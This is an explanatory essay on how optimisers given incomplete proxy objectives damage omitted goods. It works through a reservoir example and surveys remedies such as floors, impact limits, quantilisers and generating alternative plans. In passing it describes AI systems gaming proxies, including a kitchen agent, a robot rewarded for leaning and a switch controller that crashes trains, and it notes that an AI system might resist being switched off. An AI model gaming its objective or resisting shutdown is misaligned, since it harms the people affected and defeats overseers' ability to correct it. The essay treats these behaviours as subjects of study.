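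A planner can fix the weighted objective by giving it the right curvature, as √electricity + √habitat would here. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) notes that such transformations add shape and scale parameters. Someone has to choose these, whereas a floor needs only one number.

### Wet years and dry years

That one number can soon be out of date, and the optimiser will not supply more than the floor requires. The floors of 9 and 4 were right for a reservoir of 49 units. The table shows what happens if the regulator keeps them when the amount of water changes.

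| Water available | Best division (h, i, w) | Best true utility | Division with fixed floors | True utility with floors | True utility with power alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.5, 18.4, 8.2 | 70 | 87, 9, 4 | 68.96 | 60 |
| 49 | 36, 9, 4 | 49 | 36, 9, 4 | 49 | 42 |
| 25 | 18.4, 4.6, 2.0 | 35 | 12, 9, 4 | 33.8 | 30 |

The marsh gets 4 units in both years. That is too little in the wet year, when it should get about 8, and too much in the dry year, when the water is worth more in the turbines. Still, the fixed floors recover much of the loss that the power objective causes without them, about nine-tenths in the wet year and three-quarters in the dry year.

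A regulator who looked at the shadow prices would see that the floor is wrong in some years. An extra unit in the marsh is worth 0.5 in all three years, because the marsh always has 4 units. The shadow price of supplying that unit is about 0.32 in the wet year, so the floor should rise, and about 0.87 in the dry year, so it should fall.

If the reservoir holds less than 13 units, no division can meet both floors, so the problem has no solution. De Weer and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback of the epsilon-constraint method. A bound that is too strict rules out every solution, and one that is too loose has no effect. They recommend Pascoletti and Serafini's method, which avoids the difficulty. The analyst sets a target for every good and a fixed proportion in which to relax the targets, and the program relaxes them together by the smallest amount that makes them achievable. With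 targets of 36, 9 and 4, relaxed in those same proportions, the program divides a reservoir of 25 units into 18.4, 4.6 and 2.0, the best division for that year.

A simpler rule would reserve fixed shares of the water, 9/49 for irrigation and 4/49 for the wetland. These shares give the best division in every row of the table because all three uses have square-root returns. The rule would work poorly for a marsh that needs a minimum depth. An *environmental flow* is the amount and timing of water left in a river for its ecosystem and the people who depend on it. It may have to be a fixed amount in some months and a share in others.

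### What happens when a weight is wrong

An objective that gives the wetland its proper value adjusts to wet and dry years automatically, because it sends water where the next unit is worth most. Its weakness is that a small error in the weight can change the allocation a lot. With square-root returns, each use gets water in proportion to the square of its weight. If the planner enters 1 for the wetland instead of 2, its share falls from 4 units to about 1.1. If the planner enters 4, its share rises to nearly 13.

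Neither mistake looks serious when measured by true utility. Halving the weight lowers the total from 49 to about 48.5, and doubling it lowers the total to about 47.5. When the weight is halved, most of the water the marsh loses goes to uses where it is worth nearly as much. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* describes the weighted sum as "fully compensatory", meaning that a large enough gain in one good can make up for any loss in another. The small fall in the total is reassuring only if the formula for the marsh is right at 1.1 units, the amount the halved weight leaves it. If the fish die at 2 units, the formula is wrong at 1.1.

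Ramirez and colleagues make a related complaint about penalties in machine learning. A penalty's weight sets a rate of exchange rather than a level, so an engineer who needs a particular level has to find the weight by trial and error. In one of their examples, a neural network had to have half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a penalty that brought the network within one percentage point of that target took seven complete training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but a method that adjusted the weight during training hit it over a wide range of settings.

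That method learns the multiplier, raising it when the constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. For the reservoir, the multiplier on wetland water would rise whenever the marsh was getting less than four units and fall whenever it was getting more. The planner sets the minimum, and the program works out the value of wetland water relative to other uses, so the two repairs become parts of one procedure. On non-convex problems, the basic version may need additional damping to converge.

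Ramirez and colleagues also object that a weight makes it easy to abandon a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a floor from 4 to 2 is a visible change of policy, while lowering a weight from 2 to 1.4 can pass for routine tuning even though it has almost the same effect on the marsh. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted objective may be better where people are willing to trade one good for another.

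### Prices versus quantities

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which kind of error matters more. A planner wants a producer to supply some good, such as clean air, that costs C(q) to produce and brings benefits B(q). The planner can either order a quantity or announce a price and let the producer choose. If the planner knows both functions, the two methods give the same result. The best quantity is where marginal benefit equals marginal cost, and a price set at that common level leads the producer to choose it. Weitzman adds in a footnote that this assumes convexity, without which there may be no price that leads to the desired output.

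Now suppose the planner has to decide before the producer learns the true cost. Near the planned quantity, marginal cost rises by C″ with each extra unit, and marginal benefit changes by B″, which is negative. Suppose marginal cost turns out to be higher than expected by an amount a.

1. Under an order, the producer supplies the planned quantity regardless.
2. Under a price, the producer cuts output by a/C″, since the last units now cost more than they earn.
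3. The cut avoids some expensive production. If each lost unit were worth just the announced price, society would gain a²/(2C″).
4. The lost units are worth more than that, because marginal benefit rises as the good becomes scarcer. This takes away −B″a²/(2C″²).

The same result holds when costs are lower than expected and the producer expands. Averaging over all possible errors, and writing σ² for the mean squared error in marginal cost, the advantage of prices over quantities is

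Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″) = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

The sign depends only on B″ + C″. Prices are better than quantities if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse if it is flatter.

In the reservoir, the good is water for the marsh and the cost is the electricity given up. With irrigation fixed at 9 units, the marsh's marginal benefit falls by 0.0625 per unit at the best division, while marginal cost rises by only about 0.007. The benefit curve is about nine times as steep, so setting a quantity is better than setting a price. A constant price of 0.5 would be very sensitive to error. If the last unit of turbine water turned out to be worth 0.51 instead of 0.50, an error of 2%, the marsh would get about 2.5 units instead of 4. If it were worth 0.49, the marsh would get about 5.4. Weitzman warns that when marginal costs are nearly flat, the smallest miscalculation produces much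 more or much less than the planner wanted.

With a smooth benefit such as 2√w, even these swings reduce the total only slightly. But if the fish survive on 3 units and die on 2.5, marginal benefit is enormous just below the threshold and small above it, which makes both B″ and Δ very large and negative. Under a price, the flow might be right on average and the fish might still die in the first year that electricity was unexpectedly valuable. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering the planes is better than announcing a price for flights, even though a price would be efficient, because too few planes would mean disaster.

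Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, because neither an order nor a price responds to it. A regulator who does not know where the threshold lies can set the floor just below it and lose the fish anyway. This uncertainty does matter when benefits and costs move together. In a drought, the marsh may need water most just when the electricity company would pay most for it. Weitzman shows that such a correlation strengthens the case for quantities, since a price would let the company cut back the marsh's water when the marsh most needs it.

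By the same formula, prices work better for some other goods. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, cites a line of research on carbon dioxide, where the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere. Five or ten years of emissions add a tiny fraction to that stock, so the benefit of avoiding one more tonne hardly changes over that period, and a tax has a strong advantage over a fixed limit. Prices also have an advantage when many independent producers supply the same good, because those with low costs will supply more of it. A price therefore suits a basin with twenty dams better than a single reservoir, unless each dam has its own stretch of river to keep alive.

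The comparison covers only two very simple instructions. Weitzman acknowledges that a planner could in principle announce the whole benefit schedule, but sets this aside because complicated instructions are hard to draw up and understand. That is a good reason when the producer is a firm with managers, but a weaker one when it is a program, which can maximise 6√h + 3√i + 2√w as easily as it can follow a single price. The planner would still have to find out what the schedule is, which is difficult.

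The planner can also use a value and a minimum together. Weitzman credits Roberts and Spence (1976) with showing that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity works better than either instrument alone, since a pure price and a pure quantity are special cases of the combination. In the reservoir example, if the objective includes all three uses but mistakenly sets the wetland's weight at 1, a floor of 3 units stops the wetland's share from falling to 1.1 and raises true utility from 48.5 to about 48.96. If the weight is correct, the floor has no effect in an ordinary or wet year, because the wetland already gets 4 or 8 units.

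### When the objective lists everything at the wrong rates

Halving one weight in the reservoir does little harm to the total, but there is no guarantee that other errors in weights will be as mild. Cross and colleagues consider objectives that include every good people care about and always rise when any of them rises. Such an objective can differ from true utility only in its trade-off rates. For example, if people value a state at 2a + b and the optimiser maximises a + 2b, both formulas increase with a and with b, but the optimiser will give up too much a to get more b.

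Their theorem applies when the set of possible states is bounded. For any level of true utility, some objective of this kind is certain to bring true utility down to that level or lower under strong enough optimisation if and only if some point on the Pareto front is at or below that level. The proof takes such a point and constructs a function that rises with every good and has its only maximum there. Because the function can curve in complicated ways, this works even for points that no weighted sum could reach.

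For the reservoir, the Pareto front consists of all divisions that use the full 49 units. The worst of them gives everything to the wetland, for a true utility of 14. A planner would choose this division if they valued water at a constant 1 per unit for power, 1 for irrigation and 1.1 for the wetland, because each unit would always be worth slightly more in the wetland. The objective that counted only power reached a true utility of 42, so an objective that includes every good but ignores diminishing returns can do much worse than one that leaves two of them out.

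Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. Its objective increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Such an objective can still be highest when the agent serves as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

Listing all the goods offers some protection, since the optimiser ends on the Pareto front and wastes nothing. In the reservoir, the worst possible state is an empty one, which leaves nothing for anybody and has a true utility of zero. No objective that rises with every good would choose it. Cross and colleagues show that the worst state can be the outcome only if there is a possible state that, compared with any other, has more of at least one good and less of at least one other. They call such cases possible but not very natural.

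They also caution that they have proved only that harmful objectives exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Estimating that likelihood would require assigning a probability to each faulty objective. A common suggestion is to treat simpler functions as more probable, but a function's probability can then take almost any value, depending on the formal language used to measure simplicity. A planner who gets weights from a careful study will probably make errors more like the halving and doubling above than like the function in the proof. A planner who multiplies quantities by constant prices, as in many accounts, is closer to the dangerous case.

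Floors also limit this kind of damage, because they exclude the ends of the front. If the floors are 20 units for power, 9 for irrigation and 4 for the wetland, the optimiser can misallocate only the remaining 16 units. The worst allocation gives all 16 to the wetland, for a true utility of about 44.8. This lower bound holds whatever the trade-off rates are, as long as the objective rises with every good.

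### Combining the interests of several parties

The weights 6, 3 and 2 depend on an assumption about how one group's gains compare with another's. Someone might reasonably reject that assumption if the electricity goes to city households, the irrigation water to farmers and the marsh to people who fish there.

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) examines three well-known rules for combining different parties' interests. The utilitarian rule adds up their utilities, with or without weights. The *Nash product* multiplies them. The third rule, which the paper associates with the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. The rules give very different results for the reservoir, where the utilities are 6√h for the households, 3√i for the farmers and 2√w for the fishers.

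| Rule | Division (h, i, w) | Utility of households, farmers, fishers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 36, 9, 4 | 36, 9, 4 | 49 |
| Nash product | 16⅓ each | 24.2, 12.1, 8.1 | 44.5 |
| Raise the worst-off | 3.5, 14, 31.5 | 11.2 each | 33.7 |

The weighted-sum rule maximises the figure in the last column by design, so that column can't be used to show that the rule is best. Someone who cares most about the worst-off party would point out that the fishers get 4 under the first rule and 11.2 under the third.

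Shilov and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on which comparisons between parties are justified. Adding utilities makes sense if one can compare gains, for example by saying that an extra unit of water helps a farmer twice as much as a fisher, even without knowing which of them is better off overall. Helping the worst-off party requires knowing who is worse off overall, but not comparing gains. The Nash product requires neither comparison, only how each party ranks and weighs its own outcomes and a benchmark from which to measure everyone's gains. If both overall well-being and gains are comparable, more rules become available, including mixtures of the average and the position of the worst-off.

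If the fishers report twice the benefit, 4√w instead of 2√w, their water rises from 4 units to nearly 13 under the sum. Under the rule for the worst-off, it falls from 31.5 to about 15, because they now seem to need less help. The Nash product still gives them 16⅓, since doubling one factor doubles the product for every division and leaves the ranking unchanged. Parties who report their own benefits therefore have a reason to overstate them under the sum and understate them under the rule for the worst-off. Shilov and colleagues mention such strategic reporting as one reason costs may not be comparable.

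They think the Nash product suits irrigation because a farmer's benefit from water depends on the crop, the soil, the season and the rain, which makes it hard for a regulator to compare benefits across farms. They also allow each party's utility to have an exponent that reflects its water rights. In a simple version, where benefit is proportional to water and the benchmark is no water, the product is largest when each farmer's share of the water equals that farmer's share of the rights. Many places already divide irrigation water this way, and the argument justifies the practice without comparing benefits between farmers.

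It also moves the difficult question to an earlier stage, the choice of parties and exponents. A wetland with no water rights has an exponent of zero, so it drops out of the product like any omitted good. Even with equal exponents, the result depends on who counts as a party. If the farmers belong to two irrigation districts and each district has a seat, the equal split becomes 12.25 units for each of four parties. The farmers together then get 24.5 units instead of 16⅓, although their crops and land haven't changed.

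### Who sets the objective

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a question of governance. He borrows from economics the idea of a *principal*, someone who delegates a task to an agent, and argues that it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system has the right objective without saying for whom. He distinguishes *shareholders*, who build, run, regulate, use or profit from a system, from *stakeholders*, who are affected by it. The two groups may overlap, and he expects the most serious failures where they do not.

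An objective that counts only power may suit the reservoir's shareholders, and a better formula will not help the farmers and fishers if the company has no reason to adopt it. LaCroix therefore asks who chose the objective, who had no part in the decision, who can inspect the system and who has the authority to challenge its use.

His example is predictive policing, in which a program forecasts where crime will occur to help police decide where to send officers. The program learns from past arrests, which reflect where the police have been as well as where crimes took place. Heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests, which attract more police. The residents bear the consequences but have the least access to the system and the least chance of correcting it.

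LaCroix notes that each group of principals added to the decision can make the objective harder to specify, because their values conflict and what they all share may be too vague to optimise. Some philosophers have proposed that people need only agree on a fair procedure for setting the objective. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who has authority, but replies that a fairly chosen objective may still be a bad proxy, and that the people affected may still be unable to tell what the system is doing.

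Floors are easier to check than weights. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a stated level is a claim that is either true or false, so others can check and contest it. A fisher with a flow gauge can find out whether the marsh received its four units. To show that the operator should have given the marsh a weight of 2 instead of 1, the fisher would need access to the program, a model of the river and an argument about what everyone else's water is worth.

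## Theory: remedies when the omitted goods are unknown or unmeasured

A planner can set a floor for the wetland or give it a weight only if somebody has noticed that the wetland matters and can measure its water. But a rare fish may be breeding in a side channel that nobody has surveyed, or people may value a river in ways that no gauge records. Several remedies need less information than a floor or a weight, but they all need some.

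### Leaving everything else as it is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an optimiser that must leave every omitted good at its starting level. In Proposition 2, they also assume that the proxy objective is true utility with the omitted goods fixed at those levels. The proxy and true utility are then equal in every state the optimiser can reach, so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

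Suppose the reservoir starts from the equal split and the objective weights power and irrigation correctly. The marsh keeps its 16⅓ units. The optimiser divides the other 32⅔ into 26.1 for power and 6.5 for irrigation, and true utility rises from 44.5 to 46.4. Without the limit, the same optimiser would have dried out the marsh and reached 47.0, so saving the marsh lowers true utility by about half a unit. The weights still have to be right. If the planner swapped the two weights, true utility would fall to 38.8 with the marsh untouched.

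The limit also preserves a bad status quo. If most of the water goes to irrigation, true utility might be 40. An optimiser that counts only power could raise true utility to 42 by taking water from the fields, but the limit doesn't allow this. Similarly, a marsh that earlier operators dried out stays dry.

Putting the limit into practice is harder. The goods to be protected are, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's words, "a presumably large and unknown set", so researchers have tried to limit how much an optimiser changes the world overall. But an optimiser has to change something to be useful, and a general rule cannot easily separate the changes people want from those they don't.

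Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, discuss a robot that earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. When a vase of water stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not depend on the vase. A rule to minimise impact would save the vase, but saving it is not always right. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the same patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery.

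A limit also needs a baseline. A marsh shrinks in a drought whatever the operator does, so holding it at last year's level could take a lot of water from other uses. One proposal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite compares the world with how it would have been if the AI agent had never existed. For a dam, this means estimating what would have happened to the river under a different operator.

### Updating the objective

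A planner can keep changing which goods the objective omits, instead of freezing the omitted goods. The choice depends on each good's sensitivity, which in the reservoir example is how much the next unit of water given to that good would add to true utility. When the water is split equally, the sensitivity is 0.74 for power, 0.37 for irrigation and 0.25 for the wetland.

In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the planner checks the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. Their Proposition 3 shows that these checks guarantee nothing by themselves, because a wasteful optimiser could still do great damage between two of them. The planner can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the optimiser off immediately, which also means gaining nothing.

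They therefore add the assumption that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning it takes from omitted goods only what it needs to increase the counted ones. By Theorem 3, if the objective counts the J goods with the highest sensitivities, any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility, because the optimiser moves resources from goods where they add less utility to goods where they add more. The move has to be small because sensitivities change as resources move, and the resulting error grows with the square of the move's size, while the gain grows only in proportion to it.

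According to Proposition 4, the planner can repeat such steps by ranking the goods again at each check. True utility keeps rising as long as the optimiser is slow enough to stay within the safe range between checks. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive goods are equally sensitive. Suppose the planner can count only one good at a time and starts with power, and the optimiser takes all its extra water from the fields. Power and irrigation reach the same sensitivity, about 0.59, at 26.1 and 6.5 units respectively. True utility is then 46.4, which is higher than at the start but well below 49.

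Proposition 5 combines updating with the impact limit. At each step the objective counts only the most and the least sensitive goods, and everything else stays fixed. If the problem is smooth and convex and meets the compactness condition of Theorem 2, this process converges to the best possible state. In the reservoir, the process gets very close in only three rounds if the optimiser finishes each round before the planner changes the objective.

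| Round | Goods in the objective | Division (h, i, w) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 16.3, 16.3, 16.3 | 44.5 |
| 1 | Power and wetland | 29.4, 16.3, 3.3 | 48.3 |
| 2 | Power and irrigation | 36.6, 9.1, 3.3 | 48.98 |
| 3 | Power and wetland | 35.9, 9.1, 4.0 | 49.0 |

Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. To choose the right goods at each step, the planner has to measure every good and its sensitivity, and measuring sensitivity means measuring true utility. People use proxies because they cannot make these measurements. The table supports the objection, since each round relies on knowing that the wetland's sensitivity is 1/√w. A planner who knew that could have put 2√w in the objective from the start.

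Counting one good at a time requires somewhat less knowledge. The planner has to know that the next unit of water is worth most in the turbines, but not by how much. To know even this, the planner must compare the turbines with every other use, including any that nobody has thought of. Updating also requires an optimiser that works slowly and lets people change its objective. A program that plans a whole season's releases at once would have to submit them a few days at a time. Neth still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing.

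### Weaker incentives

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests do not measure. The critics would rather pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even when the bonus makes people work harder.

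Suppose a dam keeper spends m days a week on the turbines and u days looking after the marsh. This work is worth 6√m + 3√u to the owner, who can measure only the turbine work. The keeper is happy to work five days and does not mind how they are divided. Working longer is increasingly unpleasant, with a disutility of (m + u − 5)².

- With a fixed wage, the owner asks for four days on the turbines and one on the marsh, and the keeper agrees. The work is worth 6×2 + 3×1 = 15.
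- With a bonus of 2 for each day on the turbines, the keeper neglects the marsh and works six days on the turbines, stopping when the cost of working longer equals the bonus. The work is worth 6√6, or about 14.7. Subtracting 1 for the keeper's extra effort leaves 13.7.

The wage and bonus payments cancel out in these totals, because the keeper receives what the owner pays. Even the best possible bonus, about 1.26 a day, gives a total of only 13.8. But if the marsh work were worth √u instead of 3√u, the fixed wage would give 13.6, and the bonus would give slightly more.

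Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula shows what the comparison depends on. If both tasks get some time and risk does not matter, the best bonus for an extra hour of the measured task is

B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the number of hours of unmeasured work that it displaces. For the keeper, d is 1, because a day at the turbines is a day away from the marsh. At four days and one, B₁ and B₂ are both 1.5, so the best bonus is zero. If one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be larger. Their Proposition 1 covers an extreme case, a building job that is worthless without some unmeasured quality such as attention to detail. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk.

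The result holds only if workers will do some work for a fixed wage with no bonus and will divide their time as asked. The owner also gives up the extra effort that a bonus would have produced.

This makes the lesson hard to apply to a program. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its rewards for cooperating with other drivers are unreliable. That can work because the car also responds to other rewards. An optimiser that counts only power sends all 49 units through the turbines whether the objective is 6√h or 0.06√h, because scaling down an objective does not move its maximum. A weaker reward protects an omitted good only if something else in the system favours that good, as in Wang and Huang's model, where the agent responds partly to what its designer really wants.

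Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend assigning easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The owner can then pay a bonus for turbine work without drawing anyone away from the marsh. This solves a conflict over the keeper's time, but not one over water, which both workers would still have to share.

### Law and custom

The keeper who looks after the marsh for a fixed wage does something that the pay does not reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask why people so often do such things. Contracts are almost always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify everything. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not cover hurricanes or rotten peas. Yet a person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract does not mention.

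Their explanation is that law and custom add terms to the contract. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose their job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. The employer does not have to think of vases in advance, because both sides know roughly what other people would consider wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need something similar. The system would have to predict which actions a community would judge wrong, and penalise those actions in its objective. They do not propose a fixed list of norms, since norms vary with community and context. This remedy can protect a good that the designer never considered, as long as other people have considered it. It does little for a good that no community norm covers. If nobody would blame a dam operator for drying out a remote marsh, predicting blame accurately would not protect the marsh. The system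 would also have to give predicted blame enough weight, so the designer would still need to set the objective correctly.

They also draw on the economic idea of selling a firm to the person who runs it, so that this person bears all the gains and losses. By analogy, a program that tags photographs for a social network might be rewarded for accurate tags and for the size of the network, and penalised for bad publicity. This would bring in goods that eventually affect the company, but not the externalities that Pigou described, because the company does not bear those costs.

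### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a strategy he calls "chill optimization", which requires much less measurement. People choose the best proxy they can, start optimising and watch whether life is getting better or worse overall. If it gets worse, they stop and look for a better proxy. They do not need to know which goods the objective omits or what anything is worth.

Suppose an optimiser that counts only power starts from the equal split and takes water from the fields and the marsh at the same rate. True utility rises from 44.5 to about 48.7, when the fields and the marsh have 6.3 units each, and then falls to 42. Stopping at the peak would give close to the best possible result, even with a very poor objective. Stopping later would still be better than never starting, until the fields and the marsh were down to about 0.3 units each. But if the fish die when the marsh is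 down to 3 units, people may notice the decline only after the loss is permanent.

Neth acknowledges several difficulties with this strategy. People may not be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling when it depends on things they cannot measure, and harm may appear only after a delay. A drought or somebody else's actions may make things worse while the optimiser is doing good. There may be legal or institutional reasons to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. The strategy also does not guarantee improvement, since true utility may fall from the first step.

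*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example of both patterns, in which a system chooses among a few possible outputs. With a proxy that overrates rare, poor outputs, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. With a proxy that overrates an already common output, true reward falls from the start. Limiting how far the system's behaviour could change did not help in this second case, and true reward under that limit fell to about 0.04. Mild optimisation is therefore safe only if the proxy is roughly right about the things the system already does.

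### Choosing at random among the better options

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, presented in 2016, limits optimisation before anyone notices harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives her example of a program whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose objective takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

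A quantiliser starts with a collection of actions that people might ordinarily take, such as past operators' decisions. It ranks them by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an optimiser that always picks the highest-scoring action in the collection.

The random choice limits the harm because a quantiliser takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as people do. If people's ordinary behaviour causes an average loss of k in goods outside the objective, the quantiliser causes an average loss of at most k/q.

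Suppose the operators have records for 100 years. In the year with the most power they dried out the marsh, which did 50 units of harm. They did no such harm in the other years, so the average loss is 0.5. An optimiser that repeats the year with the most power does 50 units of harm. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks one of the ten best years for power at random, so its expected loss is 5, exactly the limit. But it still has a one in ten chance of drying out the marsh. If it makes a new choice every year for 20 years, the chance that it does so at least once is about 88%, which may matter more than the low average loss if the fish cannot return.

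Cross and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, for instance with quantilisers, because an objective can match people's values almost everywhere and still give its highest score to a disaster. In one of their examples, a program controls two railway switches, which allow four settings. Its objective scores three of them exactly as people would but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so an optimiser chooses the fourth. A quantiliser that started from the past decisions of signalling staff would very rarely choose that setting, because the staff hardly ever did. Cross and colleagues add that such systems might be easier to correct when people discover the mistake.

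These advantages depend on the behaviour the quantiliser starts from. If operators have routinely dried out the marsh to generate more power, a quantiliser may do so even more often. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also finds that the quantiliser offers the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its proxy score. Without that limit, a large hidden benefit in some of people's actions could make the average look acceptable despite a large hidden harm in others. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

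Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play. In one, the true goal was to move a hopping robot forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In all three tasks, quantilisers did better than a system trained to maximise the proxy. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

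Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated true quantilisers, which may have weakened the guarantee. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

### Generating different plans

A quantiliser picks one of the better options at random. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) proposed showing people several high-scoring plans and letting them choose. Very different plans may score almost as well as the best one, and people can judge them on goods the model omits.

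The first step is to find the highest score and choose how much of it to give up. The computer then searches for a plan that gives up no more than that amount and uses as little as possible of what the earlier plans used. It repeats the search to produce more plans.

In the reservoir example, the highest score on an objective that counts only power is 42. If the planner accepts a score 5% lower, the turbines need only 44.2 units of water, because the last units add little power. Sending the other 4.8 units to the fields raises true utility from 42 to about 46.5, sending them to the marsh raises it to about 44.3, and dividing them between the two in the ideal proportions raises it to 47.8. All three plans produce the same power, so the model scores them equally, but farmers and fishers can tell them apart.

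Nobody has to put a value on the marsh or even mention it in advance. Someone looking at a plan may realise only then that it would flood a footpath or save a breeding ground. The same approach suits energy planning, where a model may minimise the cost of a power system but leave out how people feel about living near turbines and pylons. A slightly more expensive system might put the turbines and pylons in quite different places.

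The method works best when many different plans have nearly the same score. If every unit of water added equally to the power score, giving up 5% of the score would free only about 2.5 units. The model must also include the choices that matter, even if its objective gives them no value. A model that allows water to go only to turbines or fields will never produce a plan that sends some to the marsh. People then have to foresee the effects of each plan, which is difficult when damage is slow or hidden, and somebody has to decide who takes part in the choice. The size of the allowance is also a value judgement, because it sets the most that the planner will sacrifice for all the omitted goods together, before anyone has identified them.

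## Computer models of rivers and land

The reservoir in the earlier examples has a fixed amount of water and a formula for true utility. At a real dam, the inflow and the price of electricity keep changing, and there is no such formula. Engineers therefore build computer models of particular dams to calculate how an optimiser would divide the water under a given objective. A modeller can change the objective while keeping the river the same, which nobody can do at a working dam.

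### A dam that counts only revenue

In *Optimal Hydropower Reservoir Operation with Environmental Requirements*, Olivares (2008) modelled one summer day at a hydropower dam. A program calculates how much water to release each hour to maximise electricity revenue at California's average hourly prices for August 2005. The turbines can take 50 cubic metres of water per second. In the main example, the day's water is enough to run them at full capacity for 12 hours.

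Without any other rules, the program runs the turbines at full capacity in the 12 hours with the highest electricity prices and releases nothing in the other 12. The objective omits the river's flow, which is at its lower bound of zero for half the day. The conflict is over timing, because all the water still reaches the river by the end of the day, but the hours without flow can strand fish.

Regulators in the United States often respond with two constraints, a minimum flow and a limit on *ramping*, the rate at which flow rises or falls. With a minimum flow, the program first gives every hour the minimum and then allocates the remaining water to the hours with the highest prices, so the river gets only the minimum in the cheapest hours. The highest minimum that the day's water allows is half of turbine capacity, which forces a steady release all day and lowers revenue by about 15%, from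 $32,685 to $27,923. Each increase in the minimum costs more than the last because it takes water from hours with higher prices. A ban on any change in flow should cost the same, since it also produces a steady release, but Olivares puts that loss at 17%.

A small second reservoir just downstream can reduce these costs by catching the surges from the turbines and releasing them evenly. If it can hold two hours of full turbine flow, each constraint costs only about 6% of revenue at its strictest.

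Olivares represented fish through constraints rather than in the objective because no generally accepted method could predict how hourly changes in flow affect fish populations. The model therefore calculates the cost of the minimum flow precisely but does not estimate its benefit.

*Valued peaks* (2025) estimates part of that benefit for a small hydropower plant on the Kuusinkijoki, a river with migratory brown trout and grayling in north-eastern Finland. The study combines a model of fish habitat, an optimiser for the plant and an estimate of income from recreational fishing. A minimum flow and a ramping limit together reduce the plant's annual revenue by 16.5%. The plant earns less for each unit of electricity, and its turbines run less efficiently. An 8% increase in fishing visits would make up for the loss.

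The 8% is a break-even figure, not a forecast that more anglers will come. It counts fishing income no matter who receives it. A plant owner who earns nothing from anglers would still lose 16.5%, which illustrates the gap between private and social returns that Pigou described. In the simulations, the plant could not meet all the environmental constraints at once, so even a planner who prioritised the river would have to choose between ecological needs.

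### Searching for release rules

Olivares could treat the day's water and prices as known. An operator planning over several years does not know how much rain will fall, and so needs a rule that sets how much water to release for a given lake level and date. A common way to find such rules is *evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search*, which has four steps.

1. The modeller sets up a water balance. Tomorrow's volume in the lake is today's volume plus inflow, minus evaporation and releases.
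2. A formula turns the state of the lake into a release. It is usually a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, u = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Σⱼ (zⱼ − cᵢⱼ)²/bᵢⱼ²). Here u is the release, and the z's are the stored volume and the date. The numbers c, b and w set the position, width and height of each curve, so changing them changes the rule.
3. The computer simulates the rule over years of recorded or artificial inflows and gives it a separate score on each objective.
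4. The computer starts with a set of random rules and keeps those that no other rule beats on one objective while at least matching them on the rest. It mixes and alters their numbers to make new rules, tests those, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

The surviving rules approximate the Pareto front. The planner can then see what each rule would do before deciding how much electricity to give up for the river. Older methods solved the problem once for each set of weights, which is slow and leaves gaps in the front.

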